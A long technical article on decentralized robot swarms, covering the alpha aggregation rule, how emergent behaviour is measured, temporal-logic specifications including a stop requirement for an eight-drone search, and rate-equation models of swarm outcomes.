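# Specifying, monitoring and stopping decentralized robot swarms

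## What a robot swarm is and who can command it

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local information under shared rules, with no robot or computer directing the whole. Each robot runs a local rule, which is a program that uses only what that robot senses or receives from robots nearby. The robots are usually simple and often identical, and engineers took the idea from social insects, fish schools and flocks of birds. Much of the appeal is that a decentralized group has no single component on which every decision depends, so it should survive losing some members and keep working as it grows. In *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020) looked back over two decades of experiments and warned that neither property comes automatically and designers have to build both in.

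An engineer can program only individual robots, but whoever pays for the swarm wants a result from the whole group, such as a searched field or an unbroken radio network. A group pattern that isn't specified in any single robot's rules is called an emergent behaviour. Dorigo and colleagues call the step from rules to pattern the micro-macro problem and consider it probably the most difficult part of the field. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues add in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* that the designer must also make sure the same rules produce no unwanted behaviour.

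### A rule that keeps robots together

The alpha algorithm is among the simplest useful local rules for aggregation, which means keeping a group of moving robots together in open space. Researchers have simulated it, run it on real robots and tried to prove properties of it. *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots*, by Winfield, Liu and colleagues, describes a robot with a short-range radio, a collision sensor with an even shorter range, and no knowledge of its own position or any other robot's.

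1. The robot drives forward.
2. At intervals it broadcasts its identity and counts the robots whose broadcasts reach it. These are its neighbours.
3. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns through 180° and drives back the way it came.
4. When the count recovers, the robot turns to a random heading and drives forward again.

Without the random turn, the swarm would collapse in on itself. The robot also steers away from anything its collision sensor detects. It reads that sensor more often than it counts neighbours, because a new count is meaningful only after the robot has finished turning.

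Four robots are enough to show the effect. Suppose the radio range is 10 metres, α is 2, and the robots start at the corners of a square with 6-metre sides: A in the south-west, B in the south-east, C in the north-west and D in the north-east. Even the diagonals are only 8.5 metres long, so every robot counts three neighbours. A, B and C then drive north while D drives east, all at one metre per step, and each robot counts its neighbours after every step.

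| Step | D to A (m) | D to B (m) | D to C (m) | D's count | What D does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3 | drives east |
| 3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 3 | drives on |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.8 | 1 | turns back |
| 5 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 2 | takes a random heading |

The other three never count fewer than two neighbours, so they never react. D comes back because its neighbour count dropped below 2. The group stays together even though D's program doesn't refer to the group, its centre or a distance from it. With α set to 1, D would have driven on until step 10, when it lost contact with B as well. Simulations by Winfield and colleagues show the same tendency in larger swarms, where a high α gives a smaller, more densely connected group than a low α.

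The rule can also fail to keep the swarm together. If α is 1 and A and C drive west while B and D drive east, each robot still counts its partner, so no count falls below the threshold and the two pairs separate for good. An α of 2 detects this split, since every count drops from three to one, but it would not detect six robots separating into two triangles. In general, any cluster of α + 1 robots that are all in range of one another satisfies the rule by itself, so the rule does not make them look for the rest. Winfield and colleagues call the inability to prevent such splits a serious limitation. *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, by Nembrini and Winfield, addresses it with a later, related algorithm that uses more information. Each robot tries to keep a set number of neighbours in common with the robots it is in contact with.

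This short rule has more than one version. In the version by Winfield and colleagues, the robot makes a random turn when the count rises back to the threshold. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015), it does so every time it regains contact with any other robot. The two versions can send the same four robots along different paths, so a proof about one does not necessarily hold for the other.

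### What counts as emergent depends on the measurement

At step 4, D had lost direct contact with A and C but could still reach both through B. The four robots had stayed together if a chain of radio links between any two of them is enough, but not if every robot must be in direct contact with all the others. Winfield and colleagues define a swarm as coherent if any break in its overall connectivity lasts less than a stated time, which someone has to choose.

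*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) illustrates this dependence with six agents that circle a common centre at equal spacing and constant speed. The paper defines each group behaviour as a test on a few measured numbers. "Milling" requires a speed above zero and equal distances from the centre, and "diffusing" requires equal distances between nearest neighbours. The six agents pass both tests, so the same motion counts as both behaviours. They fail the test for "aggregating" by a wide margin, because it requires their bodies to fill the area that the group encloses. The result also depends on how long an observer watches. In a simulation that began from random positions, milling appeared only after about 100 seconds, so an observer who stopped after one minute would have missed it.

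A monitor can miss a swarm's pattern if it measures the wrong quantity. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, recorded real robots performing a behaviour named Fireworks, in which they repeatedly gather and spread out. The team first applied two standard measures of collective order. Polarisation is near 1 when all robots head the same way, and milling order is near 1 when they all circle the group's centre. In Fireworks the outward headings point in every direction and cancel, so neither measure exceeded the chance range in any recording, and a monitor built on them would have reported disorder. The team then computed a radial index, the average of cos 2*a*, where *a* is the angle between a robot's heading and the direction straight out from the group's centre. Motion straight in or straight out gives +1, and motion around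 the centre gives −1. This index exceeded the chance range in eight of nine recordings. On the smallest robots it averaged 0.65, while polarisation averaged 0.16 and milling order 0.06.

Vega and Nowzari go further and argue that emergence is ultimately subjective, because it depends on what the observer knows about the mechanism as well as what they measure. The circle in their example could come from six points on one rigid turntable, from objects that outside forces carry around, or from robots that each turn one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they do not. Recorded positions alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. This is a good argument about the word "emergence", but it matters less in practice than it might seem to. Once somebody has defined the behavior by a measure, a threshold and a time window, whether the robots meet that definition is a matter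 of fact. However, an assessor who wants to know how the group would respond to a lost robot or a new order has to examine the mechanism as well as the positions.

### Coordination through traces

Monitoring a swarm's radio messages can miss some of its coordination, because robots, like animals, can also coordinate through marks they leave in a shared environment. Biologists call this stigmergy, which the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described in 1959. When termites build a nest, one termite's work prompts another to add to it, so the half-built structure carries information between termites that may never meet.

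Robots can also coordinate by leaving traces in physical material or in data. *Buzz*, a programming language for swarms (Pinciroli, Lee-Brown and Beltrame, 2015), provides a "virtual stigmergy", a table of values that all the robots share without a central computer. One robot can mark a task as finished, and another can read the entry and move on to a different task. Unlike a radio call, a trace can remain after the robot that left it shuts down. If a faulty robot marks an unsearched area as searched and then shuts down, the other robots will keep avoiding that area until something corrects the entry.

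### Three arrangements that share a name

Journalists, soldiers and engineers use the word "swarm" for groups with very different chains of command. Most drone light shows are scripted fleets, in which each drone flies a path that someone planned in advance. Vega and Nowzari compare such a show with six conditions drawn from common definitions of a swarm. The show has many similar members and a recognisable group pattern, but its drones follow a central plan and do not choose their actions from what they sense. It meets the same conditions as the 75,000 rubber ducks that float down the river in an annual Chicago race, while a flock of starlings meets all six. A script helps whoever is responsible for safety because the intended outcome is written down before take-off, but a planning error can reach every drone that flies the plan.

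Military programmes mostly pursue a different arrangement, in which one operator gives tasks to a group and software works out the details. The American armed forces are still moving towards it. In January 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they used at least one trained operator for each drone, steering it by remote control in all but the most basic tasks. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition that began that month, seeks software that turns plain-language orders into machine commands for a whole fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps to run it, wants people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in the way they already command. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had advanced the programme by 19 November, with the operator "at the center of autonomous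 operations". The French company Thales has a similar aim for its SwarmMaster system, which has begun flight trials, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

Ukraine already uses this arrangement in combat. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe linked drones whose software helps pick the one best placed to continue a mission, based on location, payload and chance of survival. A human operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, report that their company's software has supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. That number shows wide use but doesn't measure how many drones coordinated on each mission or how much they decided among themselves.

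In the remaining arrangement, the robots coordinate only with their neighbours, as in the alpha algorithm. This is a robot swarm in the strict sense, and it is still largely confined to laboratories. The best-known example is the Kilobot swarm, in which a thousand very small robots assembled themselves into shapes. Dorigo and colleagues knew of no real-world application in 2020, and the military systems of 2026 do not clearly change that, because an operator still gives each group its tasks.

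Public performances in Canada combined features of centralized and decentralized control. Imran and colleagues put three groups on stage, typically twelve tabletop robots, four caged drones and six human-sized robots with arms. Each robot had a separate program that followed decentralized rules written in Buzz, but it received the position of every other robot in its group. One ground station ran all the programs for the tabletop robots, so its failure would have stopped that whole group. The drones and the large robots computed their own movements on board.

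Universal broadcasting suits small swarms. If every robot receives a message from every other robot in each round, six robots receive 30 messages in total, whereas a thousand would receive 999,000. An alpha robot receives messages only from the few robots that can physically fit within its radio range, and that number is the same in a swarm of 100 as in one of 10,000.

A fleet can also change its arrangement during a mission. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose fleets that follow a central planner in good conditions and fall back on local rules under stress. For each region of the fleet, the control software compares the disadvantages of central control, which grow with congestion, jamming or a lost link, with those of local control, which include poorer solutions and the later work of reconciling the robots' separate records. Different thresholds for leaving central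 control and returning to it prevent rapid switching between the two. The proposal addresses a weakness of central control, which fails when communication does, but it complicates the question of who is in command. One of the triggers for leaving central control is a suspicion that an attacker has taken over the central node, in which case the robots reject its orders. This rule keeps a hijacker out, but it could also make the fleet ignore a genuine order to stop if the order looked anomalous enough.

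Anyone who fields or has to approve a decentralized swarm therefore faces three questions. Can people specify the outcome they require when it is not written into the robots' rules? Can they tell whether a running swarm is producing that outcome, given how much the answer depends on the measure they choose? Can they stop the swarm when there may be no central component to switch off?

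## Writing the specification

A specification states what a system must do and must never do, precisely enough for someone to check the system against it. A swarm needs one for the individual robot and one for the whole group, because its performance depends on emergent behaviour, as Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022).

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, a process for arguing that a swarm is safe, note that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots cover individual machines and leave out hazards that arise only in a group. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets in a public cloakroom. Several robots can together block a fire exit even if each one drives carefully. A group-level specification has to describe such group-level conditions directly. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized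 Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) does so by listing states and events separately for the robot and for the shape that the robots form.

### Always and eventually

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as two drones colliding. A liveness property is a statement that something required eventually happens, such as the drones searching the whole field. A specification needs both, because a swarm could satisfy the safety properties by doing nothing and the liveness properties while behaving recklessly.

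The two kinds also differ in whether a recording can prove a violation. A collision happens at a definite moment, so a recording can show that the swarm broke the rule. A recording that ends with the field still unsearched doesn't prove failure, because the swarm might have finished later. Practical specifications usually include a deadline so that a recording can prove this kind of failure too.

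Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. It treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of moments and adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- □p, "always p", means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- ○p, "next p", means that p is true at the next moment.

The operators can be combined, and their order matters. Let p be "robot D has at least two neighbours", where D is the robot that drove away from the other three in the earlier example. □p is false because D's neighbour count fell to one at step 4. □◇p means that whenever D has fewer than two neighbours, it later has at least two again. ◇□p is stronger, because it means that from some step onward D always has at least two neighbours.

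### Four steps from robot to swarm

*On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) applies this notation to the alpha algorithm. It proposes four steps: specifying the robot, combining the robots into a swarm, specifying the desired emergent behaviour, and trying to prove that the swarm produces it.

To specify the robot, they simplified it. It moves on a grid, faces north, south, east or west, ignores collisions and has an α of 1, so it reacts only when it has no neighbour at all. Its safety property is a list of permitted actions: drive forward, turn 90° and drive, or turn round and drive. A second formula fixes which action it takes:

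| Robot's state | In contact with another robot? | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | yes | drives on | forward |
| forward | no | turns round and drives | coherence |
| coherence | no | drives on | coherence |
| coherence | yes | turns left or right at random and drives | forward |

Winfield and colleagues call this second formula the robot's liveness property. By the usual definition it is another safety property, because a robot that took the wrong action would violate it immediately.

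The swarm's specification joins all the robots' specifications with "and", and adds that exactly one robot acts at each moment. It doesn't fix the order in which they act, so a proof would have to cover every possible order, including those in which a robot loses contact and never gets another turn. Real robots do not wait forever, so a designer would normally add a fairness assumption for each robot, □◇(robot i acts).

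The desired behaviour rests on a definition of contact, which an earlier version of the paper, *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, writes out in full. Robots i and j are in range if

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) < r,

where r is the radio range. A robot is connected if at least one other robot is in range. The team then wrote two candidate properties:

- Property 1: □◇(∀i: connected(i)). Again and again there comes a moment when every robot has at least one neighbour.
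- Property 2: ◇□(∀i: at least k other robots are in range of i). From some moment on, every robot always has at least k neighbours.

Both formulas use the positions of all the robots, which no single robot has access to. This is allowed because a specification describes the swarm as an outside observer would see it, and the local rule does not have to use the same information.

Neither formula rules out the splits that the alpha algorithm allows. A swarm split into separate pairs can satisfy property 1, and one split into separate groups of k + 1 robots can satisfy property 2. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this for property 2.

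Under the simplified rule, a robot changes its heading only after losing contact. If every robot is connected from some moment on, each one soon drives straight ahead forever, and in open space only robots with the same heading can stay in range of each other. Property 2 can therefore hold only if the whole swarm drives off in one direction or splits into groups that each keep a single heading.

A better formula puts the earlier definition of a coherent swarm into symbols: □◇≤τ(∀i, j: a chain of radio links joins i and j). The formula holds if, at every moment, the swarm is connected or will be within τ seconds.

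The last step is to prove that the swarm's specification implies the property. Winfield and colleagues gave an automatic theorem prover a version of the specification rewritten for a finite grid and a fixed number of robots. They reported that such proofs were possible but slow. If a proof fails, the designer changes either the local rule or the expected property and tries again.

### Shares, deadlines and probabilities

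Winfield and colleagues wanted guarantees because they thought few real applications would accept a behaviour that only might emerge. In *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) object that a logic with only true and false suits randomly behaving systems poorly. An alpha robot turns at random, so there is always some possible run that goes wrong, and a strict property is false whether such runs are common or happen once in a billion.

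Hardware failures lead to the same conclusion. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down during a mission, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all of them survive is only 37%. A requirement that begins "every robot always" would fail in most missions, even if the swarm did its job in all of them. A more useful requirement has the form "with probability at least p, at least m robots do something within T seconds."

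*Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) observes that formulas about "all robots" or "some robot" cannot limit how many robots are in one place. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) solves this with the expression [a, m], which is true when at least m robots satisfy a. If a means "is over the reservoir", then [a, 2] ∧ ¬[a, 6] means that two to five robots are there.

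The notation also distinguishes two requirements that sound alike in English. The formula □◇[a, 5] means that five robots are repeatedly over the reservoir at the same time, while [□◇a, 5] means that five robots each keep returning to it, perhaps never together. Sahin and colleagues use such formulas to plan every robot's path in advance, which produces a scripted fleet, but the formulas can describe a decentralized swarm equally well.

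*Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds probabilities to the counts. In one test, fewer than half of the agents were allowed in one region until at least a third had reached another. With four agents, the guaranteed probability of success was 1.0, 0.61 or 0.34, depending only on where they started. A specification that requires a certain probability therefore also needs to state the starting conditions. The method also requires each agent to know how far the whole group has progressed, which agents in a decentralized swarm would have to work out from local messages.

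The *AERoS* requirements for the cloakroom state tolerances in plain language. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds. There must be fewer than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second without faults, and fewer than two with them. If half of the robots suffer motor faults in half of their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. The team chose each threshold by starting from a hazard, finding a quantity that measures it, and asking what the hardware could realistically achieve.

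Percentage limits need care in small swarms. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used the 10% rule in a cloakroom with five robots, where one robot is 20% of the swarm. The rule allows no stationary robots in any swarm of ten or fewer.

The same study wrote its fire-exit rule in both styles. The strict version, `A [ G !"unsafe_red" ]`, means that in every run no robot ever enters the zone in front of the exit (A stands for all runs, G for always and ! for not). The probabilistic version, `P=? [ F<=T "unsafe_fireexitsblocked" ]`, is a query for the probability that a robot enters it within T time steps. When the strict version fails, the designer gets an example run to study, while the probability shows how serious the problem is. The problem was serious in this case. In five trials with real robots, a robot was in the zone for an average of 73 out of 200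 seconds. The robots searched by random walk, and their local rule did not refer to the exit.

### Property-driven design

Most swarm developers write a local rule, watch what the group does and adjust the rule until the behavior looks right. Brambilla and colleagues call this "code-and-fix" and propose starting with the specification instead. In property-driven design, the developer first states the properties the swarm should have, then builds a mathematical model of the swarm and improves it until it has those properties. The developer then moves to simulation and finally to real robots, returning to the model whenever the results disagree with it. Brambilla, Brutschy and colleagues (2014) later called such a model prescriptive because it comes before the robots and serves as their blueprint.

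Their example is a swarm that has to gather on either of two black spots, A and B, on an arena floor. They wrote the main property for PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models:

`P=? [F<=1000 (a=N_total)|(b=N_total)]`

This stands for the probability that, within 1,000 seconds, every robot is on A or every robot is on B. A second property required a complete group, once formed, to last at least 10 seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

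In the first local rule, a robot stopped on any black spot it found and left again with a fixed probability. The model failed the second property at every swarm size, and did badly on the first in larger swarms. The team then changed the rule so that a robot was more likely to leave when it sensed few others nearby. The new model satisfied the second property at all three sizes and gathered far more often:

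| Robots | Gathered within 1,000 s: first rule, model | Revised rule, model | Revised rule, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs |

Ten real robots gathered in time in all ten trials. The larger simulated swarms did worse than the model predicted because the model left out the time robots spend avoiding and blocking each other. After the team allowed for this, the model's figure for 50 robots dropped to 0.01.

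The example supports the method, since the properties exposed a bad rule before anyone had built anything. It also shows two ways a formula can go wrong. Because the team wanted the probability to be as high as possible, the main property sets no minimum, so a swarm that gathers in only 2 runs out of 100 does not violate it. The team also wrote "for at least 10 seconds" as `G>=10`, which in PRISM refers to every moment from the tenth second onwards. Ten seconds of stability would be `G<=10`. Someone other than the author should translate each formula back into words.

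### A specification for eight drones

Suppose eight drones have 20 minutes to search a square field with 400-metre sides, divided into 64 cells of 50 by 50 metres. They fly at up to 5 metres per second and no higher than 40 metres. The specification has four requirements:

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Any two drones stay at least 3 metres apart, unless both are on the ground. | □ ∀i≠j: (air(i) ∨ air(j)) ⇒ dist(i, j) ≥ 3 |
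| Coverage | With a probability of at least 0.95, the drones photograph at least 61 cells within 20 minutes. | P≥0.95 [◇≤1200 (seen ≥ 61)] |
| Losses | With a probability of at least 0.99, the swarm loses no more than one drone in 20 minutes. | P≥0.99 [□≤1200 (lost ≤ 1)] |
| Stop | Within 30 seconds of the stop command, every drone is in its safe state and stays there. | □(stop ⇒ ◇≤30 □ ∀i: safe(i)) |

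Most of the difficulty lies in the definitions behind these symbols.

**Separation.** The distance between drones is measured horizontally, ignoring height. If it included height, one drone could satisfy the rule while hovering directly above another, and the two would collide when both came down to land. The rule is strict, so guaranteeing it requires assumptions. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves a similar rule for every pair of drones and every swarm size. The guarantee holds only if each drone starts far enough from the others and its collision filter finds a permitted position at every time step.

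The proof also depends on drones sensing each other early enough. If the eight drones update their positions five times a second, two of them can get 2 metres closer between updates. If each position may be wrong by half a metre, a drone has to react to any other that appears to be within 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, plus its braking distance.

**Coverage.** A cell counts as seen when a drone has taken usable pictures of all of it. An entry in the swarm's shared table is not enough, because the entry may be wrong. The deadline has to be physically possible. If each camera sweeps a strip 25 metres wide, eight drones flying at full speed without overlap would need 160 seconds to cover the area, so a 20-minute deadline leaves ample time for an inefficient decentralized search. The probability applies only to missions in which nobody gives the stop command.

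**Losses.** A drone counts as lost if it crashes or if no other drone has heard from it for a minute. The limit on the group's losses determines how likely each drone can be to get lost. If every drone has a 2% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the probability of losing at most one is 0.98⁸ + 8 × 0.02 × 0.98⁷ = 0.9897, which just misses the target. At 1.9%, the swarm meets it. If the specification allowed no losses, 15% of missions would fail at the 2% rate. The calculation is not valid if one gust of wind or one software error can bring down several drones together, because the losses are then not independent.

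**Stop.** The safe state is on the ground with the rotors off. Hovering would be quicker to reach, but a drone cannot stay in the air once its battery is empty. A descent from 40 metres at 2 metres per second takes 20 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds for the command to arrive and the drone to react. Without the second □, the specification would allow a drone to land and immediately take off again.

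The clock starts when the operator presses the button. If it started when a drone received the command, a drone that never received it would satisfy the requirement even if it kept flying. "Every drone" includes drones counted as lost, because a drone that has lost its radio link may still be in the air. The specification does not prescribe how the command reaches the drones.

### How a specification goes wrong

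Eight drones that never take off satisfy three of the four requirements and fail only the coverage requirement. They keep their distance, none is lost, and they are already in the safe state. They would also satisfy "stay connected" if someone added it, provided they started within radio range of each other. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues describe the same conflict for a self-driving car in a crowded market square, where the safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, but the car may then get nowhere.

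Rules against idleness also have loopholes. *AERoS* requires every cloakroom robot outside the delivery site to move at least once every 100 seconds, but a robot that shuffles back and forth meets this rule. In the 2024 cloakroom simulations, robots were more often avoiding obstacles than searching for, picking up or delivering items. A limit on stationary robots does not catch this, because the robots are moving. The team noticed because it had written extra properties to compare the two kinds of activity.

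A specification covers only the behaviour it lists. The table for the eight drones doesn't mention the edge of the field, so a drone could cross a busy road without breaking any rule, and a proof, test or monitor built from the table would not catch it. Once someone notices the gap, it is easy to add the rule □ ∀i: air(i) ⇒ inside(i). In *SwarmNxt* (2026), a platform for experiments with real drone swarms, a supervising program applies a similar rule to each drone, landing it if it leaves a set zone or if its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Anyone who adopts this landing rule for the eight drones must also decide whether a drone that has landed itself counts as lost.

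*AERoS* addresses omissions by tracing how one robot's failure could spread to its neighbours and then to the whole swarm, and by having a safety engineer review the resulting requirements. These steps make gaps less likely, but no method can show that a list of hazards is complete.

Missing assumptions cause a different kind of error. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a program from this requirement reports that none exists, because nothing in the specification rules out the walls moving and hitting the robot. The specification has to state that the walls are stationary, even though a person would take this for granted.

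That mistake at least shows up immediately. Assuming too much is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and the problem appears only in the field. If the separation proof for the eight drones assumes winds below 8 metres per second, the guarantee no longer holds once the wind exceeds that speed, even if no two drones have yet come close to each other.

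## Predicting the collective outcome from the robots' rules

After specifying what a swarm must do, a developer has to predict what a given local rule will make it do. The developer can simulate every robot, but each run covers only one set of conditions, and larger swarms take longer to simulate. A macroscopic model instead uses equations that describe only how many robots are in each state, so modeling 5,000 robots takes no more calculation than modeling five.

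### From a robot's program to equations

Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, derive such a model from the program that each robot runs:

1. List the robot's states and draw an arrow for every possible change from one to another. Merge states whose differences don't matter. Wandering, detecting objects and avoiding obstacles can all count as "searching".
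2. Estimate a rate for each arrow, which is the chance per second that a robot in the first state moves to the second.
3. Write one equation per state. Robots that enter the state add to its number, and robots that leave it subtract. These are the rate equations.
4. Set every change to zero and solve for the steady state, in which as many robots enter each state as leave it.

The second step is the hardest, though geometry is sometimes enough. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, models an experiment in which small robots pull sticks out of holes in the floor. One robot can lift a stick only halfway, so it grips the stick and waits for a second robot to pull it out. A searching robot drives at 8 cm per second and detects sticks across a strip 14 cm wide, sweeping 112 square centimetres per second. The arena covers about 5,000 square centimetres, so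 the robot finds any particular stick at a rate of about 0.02 per second.

When developers can't calculate the rate from geometry, they measure it with one or two robots or adjust it until the model matches data from the whole swarm. If they adjust it, the model's match with those data is only weak evidence that the model is correct.

### A cluster with constant rates

Suppose free robots join a cluster at a rate of 0.2 per second and robots in the cluster leave it at 0.05 per second. If C of the N robots are in the cluster, the rate equation is

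dC/dt = 0.2(N − C) − 0.05C.

The right-hand side is zero when C = 0.2N/0.25, so on average 80% of the robots are in the cluster. Any gap between C and this steady value shrinks by 63% every 4 seconds. Individual robots keep joining and leaving even at the steady value. In a swarm of 1,000, 40 join and 40 leave every second.

The rate equation gives only the average. In this example each robot is in the cluster with probability 0.8, independently of the others, so the number in the cluster has a standard deviation of √(N × 0.8 × 0.2). A swarm of 10 robots has an average of 8 in the cluster, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and a swarm of 1,000 has an average of 800, with a standard deviation of 13. If the specification requires at least 70% of the robots to be in the cluster, the small swarm violates it 12% of the time and the large one almost never does, although the rate equation gives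 an average of 80% for both.

To calculate the spread in general, a developer needs the master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible combination of counts over time. Averaging this equation gives the rate equation. Ten robots with two states have only eleven possible combinations, but for most realistic swarms the master equation is too complicated to solve exactly.

### Two stable outcomes

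Now let robots leave less readily as the cluster grows. The joining rate stays at 0.2, while the leaving rate drops to a quarter of its value with every further 30% of the swarm in the cluster. For 1,000 robots this gives:

| Robots in the cluster | Leaving rate (per second) | Robots joining per second | Robots leaving per second | What the cluster does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 | 180 | 127 | grows |
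| 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 160 | stays |
| 350 | 0.40 | 130 | 140 | shrinks |
| 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | tips either way |
| 650 | 0.10 | 70 | 65 | grows |
| 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 40 | stays |
| 900 | 0.03 | 20 | 28 | shrinks |

A cluster that starts well below 500 robots settles near 200, and one that starts well above 500 settles near 800. If half of all missions end near each size, the average is 500, but the cluster never stays at that size. The spread around 800 is now about 25 robots instead of 13, because the robots no longer act independently and each departure makes the next one more likely.

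A small change in a rate can also remove one of the outcomes. If the joining rate rises from 0.2 by slightly more than 8%, the cluster of 200 grows past about 320 and continues to about 840. It then stays large even if the rate returns to 0.2, until the rate falls below 0.185. A 10% error in one estimated rate can therefore make the predicted cluster several times too small.

With ten robots, the master equation for the same rule gives a single peak, at nine or ten robots in the cluster, instead of two separate outcomes. The distribution has a long tail below the peak, with five or fewer robots in the cluster 23% of the time. A swarm this small moves back and forth across the tipping point by chance.

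Robots with this kind of rule exist. In *Modeling Self-Organized Aggregation in a Swarm of Miniature Robots*, Correll and Martinoli took their rule from measurements of cockroach larvae. A resting robot starts moving again with a probability of 1/49 per second if it has one neighbour, and 1/1,306 if it has four or more. They simulated twelve robots, each 2 cm long, in an arena 1 metre across, with 1,500 three-hour runs for each of three communication ranges. With a 7 cm range the robots stayed scattered, while with a 12 cm range they tended to gather in one cluster. Their model showed the same change as the chance of meeting another robot increased, and it matched the 10 cm runs closely when that chance was 0.03 per second.

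One of the model's outputs is the average number of robots in a cluster of twelve. In any single run that number is either 0 or 12, so an average of 3 means a quarter of the runs have formed the full cluster.

### A model of the alpha algorithm

The alpha algorithm is harder to model because its robots move in open space and react to how many neighbours they have. In 2008 Winfield and colleagues modelled it with a separate state for each possible number of neighbours. They also distinguished robots driving forward from robots that had turned back after losing contact, and gave both kinds substates for avoiding collisions. Each state has an equation for the number of robots in it. For example, the number driving forward with no neighbours at the next radio check is the current number, plus those that turned back without regaining contact, minus those that have come into range of another robot.

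The team calculated the rates from geometry alone. The radio range was 2 metres, the speed 0.15 metres per second, and each robot counted its neighbours every 3 seconds. Between two counts, a pair of robots can move at most 0.9 metres further apart, so a robot can lose only neighbours that are more than 1.1 metres away. If the neighbours are evenly spread, 74% of them are that far away. The team then sampled random speeds and headings to estimate the chance that such a neighbour moves out of range.

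For comparison, the team simulated 40 robots with α set to 5, 10 and 15, in ten runs of 10,000 seconds for each value. The model predicted the main result correctly without any fitting. For each α, the number of neighbours per robot followed a bell-shaped curve in both model and simulation, and the two curves peaked in nearly the same place. The model also explains why the swarm holds together. A robot is more likely to gain a neighbour than to lose one when it has fewer than about α − 1, and more likely to lose one when it has more. The swarm would scatter if losses were more likely at every count, and clump if gains were.

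To find the source of the errors, the team also ran the equations with rates measured in the simulation. The model still predicted too few robots turning back and too many driving forward, so its structure had to be at fault. In the model, a robot can lose only one neighbour at a time, whereas a simulated robot could lose two within 3 seconds.

The model made more errors with the geometric rates. At α = 5 and α = 10 it predicted too many robots with very high neighbour counts. At α = 10 and α = 15 it predicted no robots with zero or very few neighbours, although the simulation had some. Winfield and colleagues mainly attribute these errors to the assumption that robots are evenly spread, which is least accurate at the edge of the swarm, where poorly connected robots usually are. Failing to predict these robots is a serious error in a safety assessment, because the algorithm is meant to prevent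 robots from having no neighbours.

The model also has a more basic weakness, which is that its formula places another robot just outside the range of every isolated one. The team started the model from four different conditions, including one in which all 40 robots had no neighbours, and took it as a sign of robustness that the model always reached the same steady state. The model recovers from complete isolation because of this formula, whereas 40 robots that have all lost contact in open space may never meet again. The model also cannot show whether the swarm has split, because it tracks only neighbour counts.

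### What the method assumes

Most rate equations assume good mixing, meaning that the robots and whatever they react to are evenly spread. Robots that avoid each other in a crowded arena break this assumption by clumping into what Lerman and colleagues call "robotic clouds". A developer can sometimes correct the model for this. In the second review, Lerman and colleagues describe robots that carry pucks to a home area and crowd together there, so the model doubles the usual encounter rate for robots on their way home. The corrected model agreed well with simulations of one to ten robots. In the model, adding a robot beyond a certain group size slows the whole job down, because the robots spend more time avoiding each other.

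A fuller remedy is to include location. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* gives every robot a position as well as a state, so its equations track robot densities across space. Densities still don't capture the shape of a group. Correll and Martinoli's equations let a cluster shrink by only one robot at a time, but if a robot leaves the middle of a line, the line breaks into two clusters.

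The method also assumes many robots acting largely independently. The number needed depends on the question. A detailed model of the stick-pulling robots matched simulations with as few as eight robots, but *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) warns that in small systems the fluctuations can be as large as the swarm.

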